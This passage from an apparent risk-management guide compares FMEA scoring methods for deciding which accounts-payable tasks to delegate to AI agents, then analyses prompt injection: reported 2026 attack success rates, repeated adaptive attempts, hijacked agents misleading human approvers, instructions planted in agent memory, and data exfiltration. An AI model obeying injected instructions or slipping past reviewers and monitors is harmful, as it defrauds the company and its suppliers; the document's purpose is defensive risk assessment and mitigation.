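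The effect of changing one rating by a point depends on the other two, because the RPN is the product of all three. *A Critical Comparison of Alternative Risk Priority Numbers* (Ciani, Guidi and Patrizi, 2019) points out that if likelihood and detection are both 8, one extra point of severity adds 64 to the RPN. If both are 2, it adds 4. The same revision can also raise one RPN and lower another that started out equal to it. In Brennan's example, ratings of 9, 1, 9 and of 9, 3, 3, with likelihood second, both give 81. If the team raises likelihood by a point and lowers the other two ratings by a point, the first RPN rises to 128 and the second falls to 64.

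### A threshold of 100

Many engineers know about these faults and use the RPN anyway. Several readers of Wheeler's article defended the RPN as an aid to judgement, saying that teams are supposed to deal with dangerous failures first, whatever their RPN. Levinson confirms that the older approach required attention for any failure with a severity of 9 or 10. Another reader thought the argument over scoring was a distraction, because the exercise is valuable for working out what could fail and what to do about it. Wheeler replies that people who have used RPNs successfully succeeded because of something else.

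The defence is reasonable for a list of repairs, because an engineer who sees a cosmetic flaw ranked above a brake failure can swap them. The defence is much weaker if a company adopts a rule such as "delegate the task if every RPN is under 100", because the number then replaces the discussion it was supposed to prompt.

Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, notes that one standard textbook recommends 100 as a cutoff for the risk priority number. Other guides advise against any cutoff, but some customers insist on one.

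Nearly half of all possible combinations have an RPN below 100, including a quarter of those with a severity of 9 or 10. The usual exception for high severity would catch a task rated 10 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 3 for detection, which has an RPN of 90. It wouldn't catch one rated 8, 6 and 2, which has an RPN of 96. On the scales for agents, those ratings could mean 20 failures a month and controls that stop 98 percent of them. About five failures a year would still get through and leave the accounts materially wrong, yet the company would delegate the task because its RPN is below 100.

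A team can also get under the threshold by splitting a failure across rows of the worksheet. For example, a failure rated 6, 6, 3 has an RPN of 108. If it has two equally common causes and the team gives each its own row, the likelihood rating in each row might drop to 5. Both rows then have an RPN of 90 and pass, although the agent fails as often as before. Splitting rows is often good practice, so a team could easily do this without intending to cheat.

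### Putting severity first

Wheeler suggests keeping the ranks but not multiplying them. The team rates each factor from 1 to 5 and writes the ratings side by side in the order severity, likelihood, detection. A failure rated 4 for severity, 3 for likelihood and 2 for detection gets the code 432. Sorting these codes from highest to lowest puts the most severe failures at the top, orders equally severe ones by likelihood, and uses detection only to break the remaining ties. Each of the 125 possible combinations of ratings has its own code.

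This can change the order considerably. Brennan reproduces an analysis of 28 failures in making silicon wafers, which includes a version of this code with ranks up to 10. A failure rated 7, 2, 3 ranked ninth by RPN, with a score of 42, but second by the code.

The weakness is that a failure rated one point more severe always ranks higher, however unlikely it is. One of Wheeler's readers asked whether 811 is really a higher risk than 799. A failure coded 811 almost never happens and someone would almost certainly catch it, while one coded 799 is slightly less severe but happens constantly and usually goes unnoticed. Another reader, Christopher Vallee, compared work at a height of 1,000 feet with work at 10 feet. If the controls at 1,000 feet are good and there are 60 incidents a month at 10 feet, the safety budget should probably go to the work at 10 feet.

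The 2019 car industry handbook also gives severity the most weight, but less rigidly. The team looks up the three ratings in a table and reads off an action priority (AP) of high, medium or low. These are the entries for the most severe failures, with a severity of 9 or 10:

| Likelihood | D = 7–10 | D = 5–6 | D = 2–4 | D = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O = 6–10 | High | High | High | High |
| O = 4–5 | High | High | High | Medium |
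| O = 2–3 | High | Medium | Low | Low |
| O = 1 | Low | Low | Low | Low |

If a failure has a high priority, the team must improve the controls or write down why the existing ones are good enough. The handbook recommends doing the same for a medium priority and leaves the choice to the team for a low priority. It also recommends that managers review any failure with a severity of 9 or 10 and a high or medium priority.

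*FMEA Risk Analysis on the Basis of Action Priorities* (Panyukov, Kozlovskii and colleagues, 2022) analyses the whole table, which has 22 high, 16 medium and 62 low entries. A failure rated 9, 6, 1 has a high priority with an RPN of 54, while one rated 3, 7, 10 has a low priority with an RPN of 210. Medium-priority failures have RPNs from 28 to 420.

Barsalou simulated 10,000 sets of ratings in which every rank was equally common. About 8 percent of the high-priority failures had an RPN below 100, and about 13 percent of the low-priority ones had an RPN of 100 or more. A team acting only on high priorities would address 3,199 failures, compared with 5,141 under an RPN threshold of 100. If it also acted on medium priorities, its workload would be about the same as under the threshold. Ratings in a real worksheet wouldn't be so evenly spread, so the saving could be larger or smaller.

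Levinson describes two other rules in the handbook that work well with the table. A control that relies on people following instructions can't be rated below 2 for likelihood, and human inspection can't be rated below 6 for detection. With these rules and the table, a catastrophic failure can never have a low priority if the only safeguards are an instruction and a person checking. That seems right for agents too, since telling an agent not to do something is at best as reliable as telling a worker.

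The low weight on detection is harder to justify for agents. Levinson describes a drill press that put holes in the wrong place when a worker mounted a part badly. About $25 of wiring stopped the drill from running unless the part was touching all three reference points, and the errors disappeared. The detection rating fell from about 8 to 2, but the priority stayed high because the severity was 7 and the likelihood was 8.

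In a factory, this encourages engineers to prevent faults instead of relying on inspection. But a company that rents an AI model can do little about how often the model makes mistakes, so most of its options are ways of catching them. If a failure has a severity of 9 or 10 and a likelihood of 6 or more, its priority is high whether the agent acts alone or a nearly perfect check is applied to every action, so the table can't help the company choose between the two.

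Two entries need particular care. The handbook gives a failure with a likelihood of 1 a low priority, even when severity and detection are both 10, because a likelihood of 1 means that the failure is physically impossible. A team that also gives a 1 to failures that are rare, or that it has never observed, could give a catastrophic failure a low priority. Panyukov and colleagues find it inconsistent that a failure with a detection rating of 1 can still need management's attention, since that rating usually means the design has ruled the failure out. For example, if an agent has no access to the bank, the team should give "releases an unapproved payment" a 1 for likelihood as well as detection.

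The table can also be as sensitive as the RPN to small changes in a rating. With a severity of 10 and a detection rating of 3, raising likelihood from 3 to 4 moves the priority straight from low to high. Panyukov and colleagues stress that the three levels describe how urgently the team should act, not how large the risk is, so a low priority is not evidence that a task is safe to delegate.

### Yes-or-no questions

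Hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) found the standard severity scale almost useless, because nearly every failure in patient care could injure someone and so scored 10. DeRosier, Stalhandske and colleagues (2002), in *Using Health Care Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, describe what the VA did instead. A team rates severity and probability from 1 to 4 and multiplies them to get a hazard score of up to 16. Then it answers up to four questions:

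1. Is the hazard score 8 or higher? If so, go to question 3.
2. Is this step a single point weakness, meaning that its failure alone would cause harm? If not, stop.
3. Does an effective control already exist? If so, stop.
4. Is the hazard so obvious that someone will notice it in time? If so, stop. If not, the team has to act.

DeRosier and colleagues illustrate the questions with the example of a hospital worker who connects the wrong gas cylinder. Identifying the gas by the cylinder's colour is a single point weakness, because paint can chip and colours look different in poor light. Connectors with pins that fit only the right cylinder are an effective control. A missing label is an obvious hazard.

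The same questions apply to an agent that pays an account nobody has confirmed. An instruction to check the account first is like the colour of the cylinder, while a program that blocks payment to any account without a recorded phone call is like the pins. Without that program, the team would have to act, because a wrong account number is hard to tell from a right one.

This method doesn't give detection a number, and multiplying the other two ratings causes fewer problems because the score only determines where to start. A catastrophic but remote failure scores only 4, but question 2 can still return it to consideration. The *HFMEA Decision Tree* (2003), a one-page version of the questions, also requires the team to write down why it stopped each time. A manager can challenge a written reason such as "the program blocks unconfirmed accounts" more easily than a detection rating of 3.

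The VA's probability scale would need changing, though. Its top rating, "frequent", means several times a year. If an agent handles 24,000 tasks a year, a failure that occurs once in 8,000 tasks would happen three times a year. Most kinds of failure would therefore get the top rating, just as most hospital failures got the top severity. Basing the ratings on failures per task would distinguish them better.

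A more serious difficulty is that the method counts a control as effective if it "eliminates or substantially reduces" the likelihood of harm. A check that blocks 96 percent of wrong payments probably qualifies, and the team would then stop. Whether the remaining 4 percent matters depends on the number and size of the wrong payments, and the method takes neither into account once the team has stopped.

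### Adding ranks, or only comparing them

Some engineers have looked for a better formula that uses the same three ratings, and Ciani and colleagues compared several. The simplest adds the three ratings. The 2018 edition of the international FMEA standard, IEC 60812, includes this version for ratings on logarithmic scales, where each step up multiplies the underlying quantity by the same factor. Adding these ratings has the same effect as multiplying the underlying quantities, which is legitimate.

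The scales for agents aren't quite suited to adding ranks. A step up in likelihood usually means about three times as many failures, while a step up in detection means at most about twice as many escapes, so adding the ranks would give detection too much weight. The sums cover every whole number from 3 to 30, but up to 75 combinations share the same sum, and Levinson's pair still ties at 21.

Another formula raises 3 to the power of each rating and adds the results, which gives 220 different values. Levinson's pair ties again unless the team weights the ratings differently. Ciani and colleagues concluded that none of the formulas they compared fixed every fault without introducing others. They also discuss methods based on fuzzy logic, which handle vague ratings such as "moderate" better but can require experts to supply hundreds of if-then rules.

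Franceschini and Galetto (2001), in *A new approach for evaluation of risk priorities of failure modes*, avoid arithmetic on the ratings altogether. The team gives severity, likelihood and detection an importance from 1 to 10, then reverses each importance so that 10 becomes 1 and 1 becomes 10. For each failure, it takes the larger of the rating and the reversed importance, three times over, and keeps the smallest of the three results:

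priority = min over S, O and D of max(reversed importance, rating)

Suppose a team rates a failure 7 for severity, 2 for likelihood and 3 for detection, and gives these factors importances of 10, 5 and 1. The reversed importances are 1, 6 and 10. Taking the larger of each rating and its reversed importance gives 7, 6 and 10, and the priority is the smallest of these, 6. The low detection rating has no effect because the team gave detection the lowest importance.

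Franceschini and Galetto tried this on four failures of a car's cooling fan, using four sets of importances, and each set ranked a different failure first. The failure rated 7, 2, 3 had the lowest RPN of the four, at 42, but came first when severity mattered most and detection least. The method makes the team state how important each rating is, which the RPN leaves implicit, but the ranking depends heavily on the importances the team chooses.

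The method also gives odd results. If all three ratings are equally important, the priority is the lowest of them, so a failure rated 2, 2, 2 ranks above one rated 10, 1, 10. And choosing the smallest or largest of several ratings only makes sense if a 6 for severity is as bad as a 6 for likelihood. Franceschini and Galetto assume that it is, but this assumption is nearly as doubtful as those behind the RPN.

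### Expected loss

The remaining approach replaces the ranks with quantities that a team can properly multiply. Kmenta and Ishii, in *Scenario-Based Failure Modes and Effects Analysis Using Expected Cost*, recommend measuring risk by probability and cost. They work with scenarios, each of which runs from a cause to its final effect. A fault that someone catches in a test and the same fault on the road are two scenarios with different probabilities and costs. The expected loss is the sum over all scenarios:

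expected loss = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + … + pₙcₙ

Here p is the probability of a scenario and c is its cost. Gilchrist had proposed something similar in 1993, according to Brennan: the cost of a failure, times the number of units, times the probability of failure, times the probability that the faulty unit reaches the customer. For an agent, the last two multiply to give the escape rate, so each row of the worksheet has

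expected loss a month = tasks a month × p × (1 − d) × c

where p and d mean the same as in the escape rate, counted for that row alone, and c is the average cost of a failure that escapes. This leaves out the cost of dealing with failures that the controls catch, which the team should add if it is large.

Brennan reports that Kmenta and Ishii compared the RPN with expected cost under the generous assumption that each rank corresponds consistently to a probability or a cost. Even then, failures with the same RPN could have different expected costs, and vice versa.

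Two accounts-payable failures show how much the methods' results can differ. In the first, the agent leaves the payment date out of a reply to a supplier. This happens in 4 percent of the 2,000 tasks it does each month, or 80 times. A clerk stops a quarter of these replies. The other 60 go out, and each costs $15 because someone has to write again, so the expected loss is $900 a month. In the second, the agent overpays a supplier by more than $10,000. This happens ten times a month, and checks stop 96 percent of the overpayments. On average, 0.4 a month get through and each costs $20,000, so the expected loss is $8,000 a month.

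The RPNs are 192 for the incomplete reply and 144 for the overpayment, so a team using them would work on the replies first, even though the overpayments cost nearly nine times as much. The table below adds a third failure, the shifted spreadsheet column that sends the next payment run to the wrong accounts. Wheeler's code uses five-point ratings, so the table converts the ten-point ratings to that scale.

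| | Incomplete reply | Large overpayment | Shifted spreadsheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, O, D | 3, 8, 8 | 8, 6, 3 | 10, 3, 3 |
| RPN | 192 | 144 | 90 |
| Wheeler's code | 244 | 432 | 522 |
| Action priority | Medium | High | Low |
| Failures a month | 80 | 10 | 0.6 |
| Share stopped in time | 25% | 96% | 96% |
| Escapes a month | 60 | 0.4 | 0.024 |
| Loss per escape | $15 | $20,000 | $900,000 |
| Expected loss a month | $900 | $8,000 | $21,600 |

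The RPN order is the reverse of the order by expected loss. The action priority table puts the first two failures in the right order but gives the shifted spreadsheet, the most expensive failure, a low priority. Wheeler's code gives the same order as expected loss here, but wouldn't if the incomplete replies cost $500 each.

These figures look more precise than they are. A rate of 0.6 failures a month means three failures in every 10,000 tasks, and few companies could run enough trials to confirm it. Even after 300 trials without a failure, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1 percent, which would raise the expected loss from the shifted spreadsheet to $720,000 a month. A likelihood rating of 3 depends on the same uncertain rate but doesn't show the uncertainty. When the calculation is written out, readers can see which number matters most and how little evidence there is for it.

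In *Cost Based Failure Modes and Effects Analysis (FMEA)*, Spencer and Rhee estimated failure rates and repair times for a planned particle accelerator with 7,200 magnets, using five years of records from an existing laboratory. To account for uncertainty, they simulated the accelerator's life 5,000 times, drawing the rates, times and part prices from ranges instead of using single averages.

Spencer and Rhee's results also show how much can depend on one debatable price, in this case the value of an hour of lost running time. Three burst cooling hoses a year for 30 years would cost about $88,000 in labour and parts, plus nearly $17 million in lost running time if each hour was worth $25,000. Nobody had settled on the right hourly value, so they tried values from $10,000 to $50,000. A company faces the same difficulty when it puts a price on a supplier's goodwill, and it can test whether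 a higher or lower price would change its decision.

Calculating expected loss also takes more work than assigning ranks. Brennan describes a car parts supplier that tried a cost-based method with separate terms for different costs and customer reactions. The staff found the formula too difficult and went back to ranking the probabilities. The version for agents has only four terms, and a team that has measured the escape rate has already estimated three of them.

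### From a ranking to a decision

If the agent's worksheet had only those three rows, the total expected loss would be $30,500 a month. If the clerk's mistakes cost $6,000 a month and delegating saved $12,000 a month in wages after paying for the agent, the company would end up $12,500 a month worse off.

If all three failures were a tenth as common, the loss would be $3,050 and the company would be $14,950 a month better off using the agent. Yet any ranking of the failures, even one by expected loss, would stay the same, so a ranking alone can't settle whether to delegate the task. Of the methods here, only expected loss also gives a total that the company can compare with the cost of a clerk's mistakes and wages. The same calculation works for intermediate arrangements, such as an agent that drafts payments for a clerk to release.

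An average is not enough when one loss could ruin the company. The shifted spreadsheet would cause an uncaught loss about once every three and a half years. A company with $500,000 in the bank couldn't survive a loss of $900,000, even if the savings in an average year were larger. The company should first rule out any arrangement where a single loss could be more than it can afford, then compare expected losses among the rest.

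Harm to people also needs a separate limit. One of Wheeler's readers suggested giving threats to life a very high penalty cost, but someone has to invent that figure, and its size then largely determines the answer. A hospital would do better to decide how many serious escapes it would tolerate in a year, possibly no foreseeable ones, and to reject any arrangement that it can't show stays within that limit.

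Expected loss is also useful for deciding what to fix. Spencer and Rhee complain that teams usually stop once they have calculated the RPNs and never check whether a change costs less than the failures it would prevent. According to Brennan, Kmenta and Ishii's rule is to make a change only if it costs no more than the expected loss. Brennan also ranks the possible changes by how much loss each would prevent, leaving out those that cost more than they would save.

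In the example, the company could take away the agent's permission to import spreadsheets and have a clerk enter bulk changes. That removes $21,600 of the $30,500 expected loss. If the clerk's extra work costs $500 a month, delegating the rest of the job leaves the company $8,600 a month better off. The shifted spreadsheet was therefore the main reason not to delegate, even though it had the lowest RPN of the three.

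## Rating prompt injection, where an attacker chooses when the failure happens

A team can't predict prompt injection from past counts, as it can with an agent's errors in reading invoices, because someone outside the company decides whether and when to try it. The worksheet still needs a row for the attack, but its likelihood and detection ratings need a different basis.

### Why past attacks are a poor guide

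Suppose one in 2,000 of the documents an accounts-payable agent reads contains an attack, and 3 percent of attacks succeed. The agent then fails on 0.0015 percent of its tasks, which corresponds to a likelihood rating of 1 or 2. If attackers learn that the agent can change bank details, they might send 200 malicious documents a month. With 2,000 tasks a month, the failure rate rises to 0.3 percent, or six successful attacks a month, and the rating rises to 5 or 6 even though the agent hasn't changed.

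The number of attacks depends partly on what attackers could steal. An agent with access to the company's bank account is a more attractive target than one that can only save drafts. Seeing few attacks in a trial at a low delegation level therefore doesn't show how often attackers will try once the company raises the level.

Unlike a leaking brake seal, an attacker also responds to defences, and even to the risk analysis itself. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine experts who rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two, because the defenders may have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they seem unlikely to work. The attacker picks the middle one, so the two attacks ranked most likely never happen.

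Keeping the analysis secret doesn't solve the problem. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, an attacker can choose plan A, which has a 30 percent chance of working, or plan B, which has a 60 percent chance. Either would kill a million people if it worked. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, cutting its death toll to 100,000, or lightly against both, cutting each toll to 200,000. A conventional analyst would expect plan B and recommend defending against it. But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work, and switches to A if it wouldn't. On average, defending only against B then saves 540,000 lives, while defending lightly against both saves 576,000.

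Attackers can easily do this kind of research on AI agents. If a company rents its model from a developer, attackers can usually rent the same model, practise in private and send only the attacks that work. The company's logs might show no failed attempts before the first successful attack.

Brown and Cox were replying to *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk* (Ezell et al., 2010), which defended using probabilities for terrorist attacks while acknowledging their limitations. It argued that every probability, whether of a bomb or a flood, depends on what the analyst knows at the time, and that expected harm is a useful first indicator of risk. Expected harm seems a fair guide for a company deciding roughly how much to spend on security, but it is less helpful for choosing between defences, because each choice changes what attackers will do.

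The dispute partly concerned a formula used in US counter-terrorism, risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. Threat is the probability of an attack, and vulnerability is the probability that it succeeds. One objection in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008) is that the formula ignores correlations between its terms. For example, suppose a company has ten agents. Attacks on five of them succeed 40 percent of the time, and attacks on the other five succeed 2 percent of the time. Attackers find out which are which and attack each of the five weaker agents once. Half the agents face an attack and the average success rate is 21 percent, so multiplying the averages predicts about one hijacked agent, but the expected number is two.

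The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) accepted the three factors as a way to think about risk but judged their product inadequate for calculating the risk of terrorism. Cox recommends choosing a defence by predicting the attacker's best response to each option. For instance, a company that plans to check every payment over $10,000 should work out how much it could lose in payments of $9,900.

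### What a 1 percent success rate means

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt has a probability p of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

At 1 percent per attempt, 100 attempts give 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
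| 3% | 26% | 95% | Nearly 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Sending a hundred emails costs an attacker almost nothing. The attacker can also send one email to each of 1,000 companies and, if 1 percent succeed, expect to hijack about ten agents. A small company is therefore at risk even if nobody would single it out.

Like repeated runs on the same invoice, real attempts aren't independent. An attacker who only repeats a failed attack will do worse than the table suggests, but one who learns from each failure can do better.

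### Success rates in 2026

AI developers now publish some injection results in system cards, the test reports released with new models. The figures below come from other publications' accounts of those cards and of OpenAI's tests. VentureBeat covers Claude Opus 4.6, and Digital Applied (2026) covers Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI's tests are covered in TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* and Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026).

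| Model and month | What the agent was doing | Attempts | Added defences | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Using a computer through its screen | 1 | None | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Using a computer through its screen | Up to 200 | None | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Using a computer through its screen | Up to 200 | Anthropic's safeguards | 57.1% |
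| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Coding in a restricted environment | 200 | None | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Coding, against an attacker who adapts | 200 per scenario | Unclear | 0.41% |
| Three GPT-5.6 models, August | Reading material from outside | Average per attempt | Unclear | 2.94% to 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Sol, October | Reading material from outside | Unclear | Unclear | 2.87% |

The risk of prompt injection can depend more on the setting than on the model. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack while coding, but when it used a computer through a graphical interface, an attack usually succeeded within 200 attempts. A coding result would therefore tell a company little about the risk to an agent that operates the bank's website.

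Direct attacks, where the agent's own user tries to override its instructions, are now much less successful. OpenAI reported success rates of about 0.05 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.01 percent for GPT-6 Sol. The figures for indirect attacks, where the instructions arrive in an email, file or web page, matter more for accounts payable because suppliers are not the agent's users.

The screen results also show that attempts are far from independent. At 17.8 percent per attempt, eight independent attempts would have reached 79 percent. Reaching that rate actually took up to 200 attempts, presumably because some attacks worked almost immediately and others hardly ever did. An average of 3 percent could likewise mean that every company's agent is slightly vulnerable, or that one agent in ten is very vulnerable and the rest are safe.

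A team also needs to know whether a reported attack success rate counts attempts or scenarios. If 0.41 percent of individual attempts succeed, an attacker who makes 200 independent attempts has a 56 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If 0.41 percent is instead the share of scenarios in which any of 200 attempts succeeds, that chance is only 0.41 percent, less than a hundredth as high.

Models are improving. The corresponding coding figure for Claude Opus 4.8 was 2.09 percent, and Anthropic reported in June that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. But a good score on one benchmark may only mean that the benchmark lacks the attacks that would work. The security company PromptArmor, which has a commercial interest in the subject, says its own benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, is the only known one with any successful attacks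 on the Gemini 4 Carbon model.

TechRepublic notes that OpenAI's percentages are not the probability of a real breach. That probability also depends on how many people attack and what a hijacked agent can do. No developer can measure either for a customer.

### Why the detection rating weakens too

Prompt injection differs from an error such as a misread digit because an attacker looks for gaps in the company's checks. Suppose a filter blocks 95 percent of known attacks and the agent obeys 1 percent of those that get through. If the two failures are independent, an attacker succeeds on 0.05 percent of attempts and has a 39 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. If the attacker then finds wording that the filter blocks only half the time, 100 attempts give the same chance.

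Planted errors measure detection fairly well when future errors will resemble past ones. A filter that stops all 59 planted attacks would seem to deserve a detection rating of 2 or 3 only against similar attacks. If all 59 are variations on one idea, the filter has passed something closer to a single test. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a large collection of attacks may be the same attack repeated, and reports that training agents on more attacks left them easier to hijack. A team should therefore count the different kinds of attack in a test and reserve some testing time for people who can see the filter's responses and adapt.

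Random checks are harder to evade than predictable ones. If a clerk inspects 10 percent of payments chosen at random, an attacker can't avoid inspection by choosing a particular amount. But the other 90 percent go out uninspected, so random checks are better for discovering a continuing attack than for stopping the first payment.

In June 2026, Microsoft reported that its red team had exploited weaknesses in human approval more consistently than any other failure mode during a year of testing deployed agents. Some reviewers had grown tired of approving requests. In several tests, an attack that began in outside material led to a serious result, such as stolen data, without involving anyone after the agent had started. A company therefore shouldn't assume that human approval works against attacks just because it works against typing errors. Microsoft describes the frequency only as "very high",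 and its testers were skilled people trying to break the systems, so the finding doesn't show how often ordinary attackers succeed.

A hijacked agent may be writing the text that a reviewer reads before approving an action. Microsoft recommends generating approval requests from the actions the agent is about to take, not from the agent's own description of them. It also recommends using fixed rules to decide when the agent must ask for approval, splitting combined actions into their parts, and requiring stricter approval for actions that are hard to reverse or could do widespread damage. An unusual number of approval requests should raise an alarm.

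In the attack row, a reviewer who sees only the agent's summary should get a detection rating of 10. A reviewer who sees the real payment instruction next to the supplier file might get an 8 until testers have tried to get an attack past that person. Monitors that judge each action separately should also get poor ratings, because Microsoft found that some attacks looked normal at every step. Detecting those attacks required looking at the whole session, which most of the systems Microsoft tested couldn't do.

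### Rating how easy an attack would be

Since nobody can predict how many attackers there will be, security engineers often rate how difficult an attack would be instead. The car industry's cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434 (2021), calls this attack feasibility. In one of its methods, the analyst rates feasibility from very low to high, based on how long the attack takes, how much expertise and equipment it needs, how much the attacker must know about the system, and how much opportunity the attacker has. The analyst then combines this rating with a separate one for impact.

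Prompt injection through a supplier's email would usually get a high feasibility rating. Anyone with an ordinary computer can email the company at any time, and copying an attack takes very little skill, though devising a good one may take more. An attack through the warehouse's delivery records would be less feasible because it requires an employee or a stolen password. The rating therefore helps distinguish between an agent's sources of information, but it is less useful for comparing two agents that read the same mailbox.

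In *Security Application of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, Schmittner and colleagues (2014) add vulnerabilities and attackers to the ordinary causes of failure in an FMEA worksheet. They rate an attack's probability from the attacker's motivation and ability, and from how reachable and unusual the system is. For accounts payable, the vulnerability might be that the agent reads suppliers' emails while it has permission to edit bank details, and the attacker might be a fraudster. The effects column is the same as for an accidental change, so a team can easily add attacks to a worksheet it has already started. But the probability is still a judgement about someone else's intentions, and the team has to revise it whenever the agent becomes a more valuable target.

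A newer proposal deals specifically with agents. OWASP, an online community led by a nonprofit foundation, publishes free security guidance, and in March 2026 it released version 0.8 of a scoring system called AIVSS. The score starts from CVSS, a standard severity scale for software flaws that runs from 0 to 10, and adds an uplift for the agent's capabilities:

uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of ten factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

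The factors include autonomy, tools and lasting memory, and each scores 0, 0.5 or 1. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already use the attack, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated it and 0.5 if it is only theoretical. The team then multiplies the total by 1, 0.83 or 0.67, depending on how strong its defences are.

In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker uses prompt injection to gradually shift an online assistant's goal. The flaw has a CVSS score of 2.1, but the assistant's factors add up to 6.5. They raise the score by 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97, or about 5.0, to a final score of 7.1, which counts as high.

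OWASP recommends 0.97 as the default multiplier because injections are often plain language and attackers can automate turning a demonstration into a working attack. With that default, the score hardly depends on the likelihood of an attack, which seems sensible for text that anyone can send.

The rest of the formula has some of the same faults as the risk priority number. It adds and multiplies ranks, and it gives all ten factors equal weight. For a given CVSS score, lasting memory therefore adds as much as broad access to powerful tools. Strong defences multiply the score by 0.67, which reduces even a 10 to 6.7, a medium score, so a company that accepted medium scores would accept any agent whose defences it considered strong. OWASP describes the 0.67 as provisional and based on consensus. It also warns against averaging scores or reading much into the difference between a 9.4 and a 9.7.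 Of its ten examples, which assume weak or no defences, seven score critical and three score high.

OWASP's advice on what to do with a score is more useful. If the uplift is much larger than the original CVSS score, most of the risk comes from how the company uses the agent. Fixing the original flaw won't help much, so the company should restrict the agent's autonomy, tools and memory, or increase human oversight.

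OWASP is also working on a version without multiplication. *AIVSS*, from CERT/CC, a software-security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has a draft table based on three factors: whether anyone has demonstrated or used the attack, how much autonomy the agent has, and how far the damage could spread. Each of the 27 combinations gets one of four priorities: defer, scheduled, out-of-cycle or immediate. If someone has demonstrated an attack that could disrupt a major business function, the priority is "scheduled" for an assistant under close supervision and the more urgent "out-of-cycle" for a specialist agent with significant autonomy. The table is for deciding how soon to fix a flaw, but its ratings do depend partly on how much is delegated to the agent.

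### Three questions for the worksheet

For deciding what to delegate, a team can replace the likelihood rating in the attack row with three questions about access:

1. Can outsiders write anything the agent reads?
2. What private data can the agent reach?
3. What can the agent send or change?

The team can find the answers mostly in the inputs and permissions it has already listed for each task. To rate severity, it assumes that an attack has succeeded and that the attacker makes the worst use of every permission. The ratings below are illustrative.

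| Task | Outsiders' text | Private data | Can send or change | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft replies | Emails | Mailbox, whole ledger | Drafts | 4 |
| Draft and send replies | Emails | Mailbox, whole ledger | Email to any address | 8 |
| Read requests and enter bank details | Emails, letters | Supplier file | Any supplier's account | 10 |
| Compile month-end totals | Invoice descriptions copied into the ledger | Ledger | Report to managers | 5 |
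| Release the payment run | None, if the list contains only checked fields | Approved list | Payments | No injection row |

It is easy to get the first question wrong, because text written by outsiders can reach an agent indirectly. The agent that compiles the totals never opens an email, but it reads ledger descriptions that a supplier wrote. For the payment run, the team can leave out the injection row only if no text from outsiders reaches the agent. Even then, the team needs rows for accidents such as paying twice.

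The second question matters even if the agent can't spend money. Cross mentions EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract data without any action by the user. If an accounts-payable agent can read the whole ledger and email anyone, one successful attack could reveal every supplier's prices.

Memory that persists between sessions can also raise the severity. Microsoft's testers found that a single successful injection could plant instructions in an agent's memory and affect later sessions. The damage might then continue after the original email is deleted, so recovery time should include finding and removing the planted instructions.

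The team can still weigh the savings from delegation against the possible losses without inventing a probability. Suppose delegation saves $12,000 a month, or $144,000 a year, and a successful attack could misdirect a $900,000 payment run. One successful attack about every six years would cancel out the savings, so the company would need good reasons to believe that attacks will succeed less often than that. If permissions limit the loss to $10,000 per attack, more than 14 attacks a year would have to succeed to cancel out the savings. Few companies could say whether to expect one successful attack in six years or one in ten, but many could be fairly confident of noticing a problem before 14 attacks had succeeded.

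### Removing the agent's power to act

A hijacked agent can do only what its permissions allow, so the best response to this uncertainty is to withhold permission to act from any agent that reads outsiders' text. The company then doesn't have to detect every attack, because some attacks can't cause the failure.

Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, draw on other fields of engineering to reach a similar position. They consider it impractical to calculate probabilities for AI systems, particularly when adversaries adapt, and point to more than 100 strategies that don't need them. These include reducing the number of places where an attacker can reach the system and putting firebreaks between users and sensitive data. They argue mainly by analogy with those other fields, but a team can easily test a firebreak in software by trying the forbidden action and seeing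 whether anything stops it.

In accounts payable, one agent could read each invoice and fill in a form with the invoice number, date and amount. A program would check the format of each entry and pass the form to a second agent, which prepares payments and never sees the invoice. The account number would come from the supplier file. An instruction hidden in the invoice might still mislead the first agent, but that agent can't pay anyone, and the form has no field that could carry the instruction to the second. The attacker could still get a wrong amount onto the form, but that is an ordinary data error, which a program can catch by comparing the amount with the order.

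The separation fails if the form has a comments box or the first agent writes a summary for the second, because either can contain an instruction. It also fails if the agent can change its own permissions. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* explains that an agent built with Copilot Studio can't add actions to itself unless someone republishes the agent.

Marking outsiders' text as untrusted within the material the agent reads is a weaker form of separation. Microsoft recommends it, and it may well make attacks succeed less often, but it works only if the agent follows the marking, whereas software that withholds access to the bank works regardless of what the agent does. If nothing an outsider writes can lead to a payment to a new account, that failure should get a detection rating of 1, provided that someone has tested the permissions.

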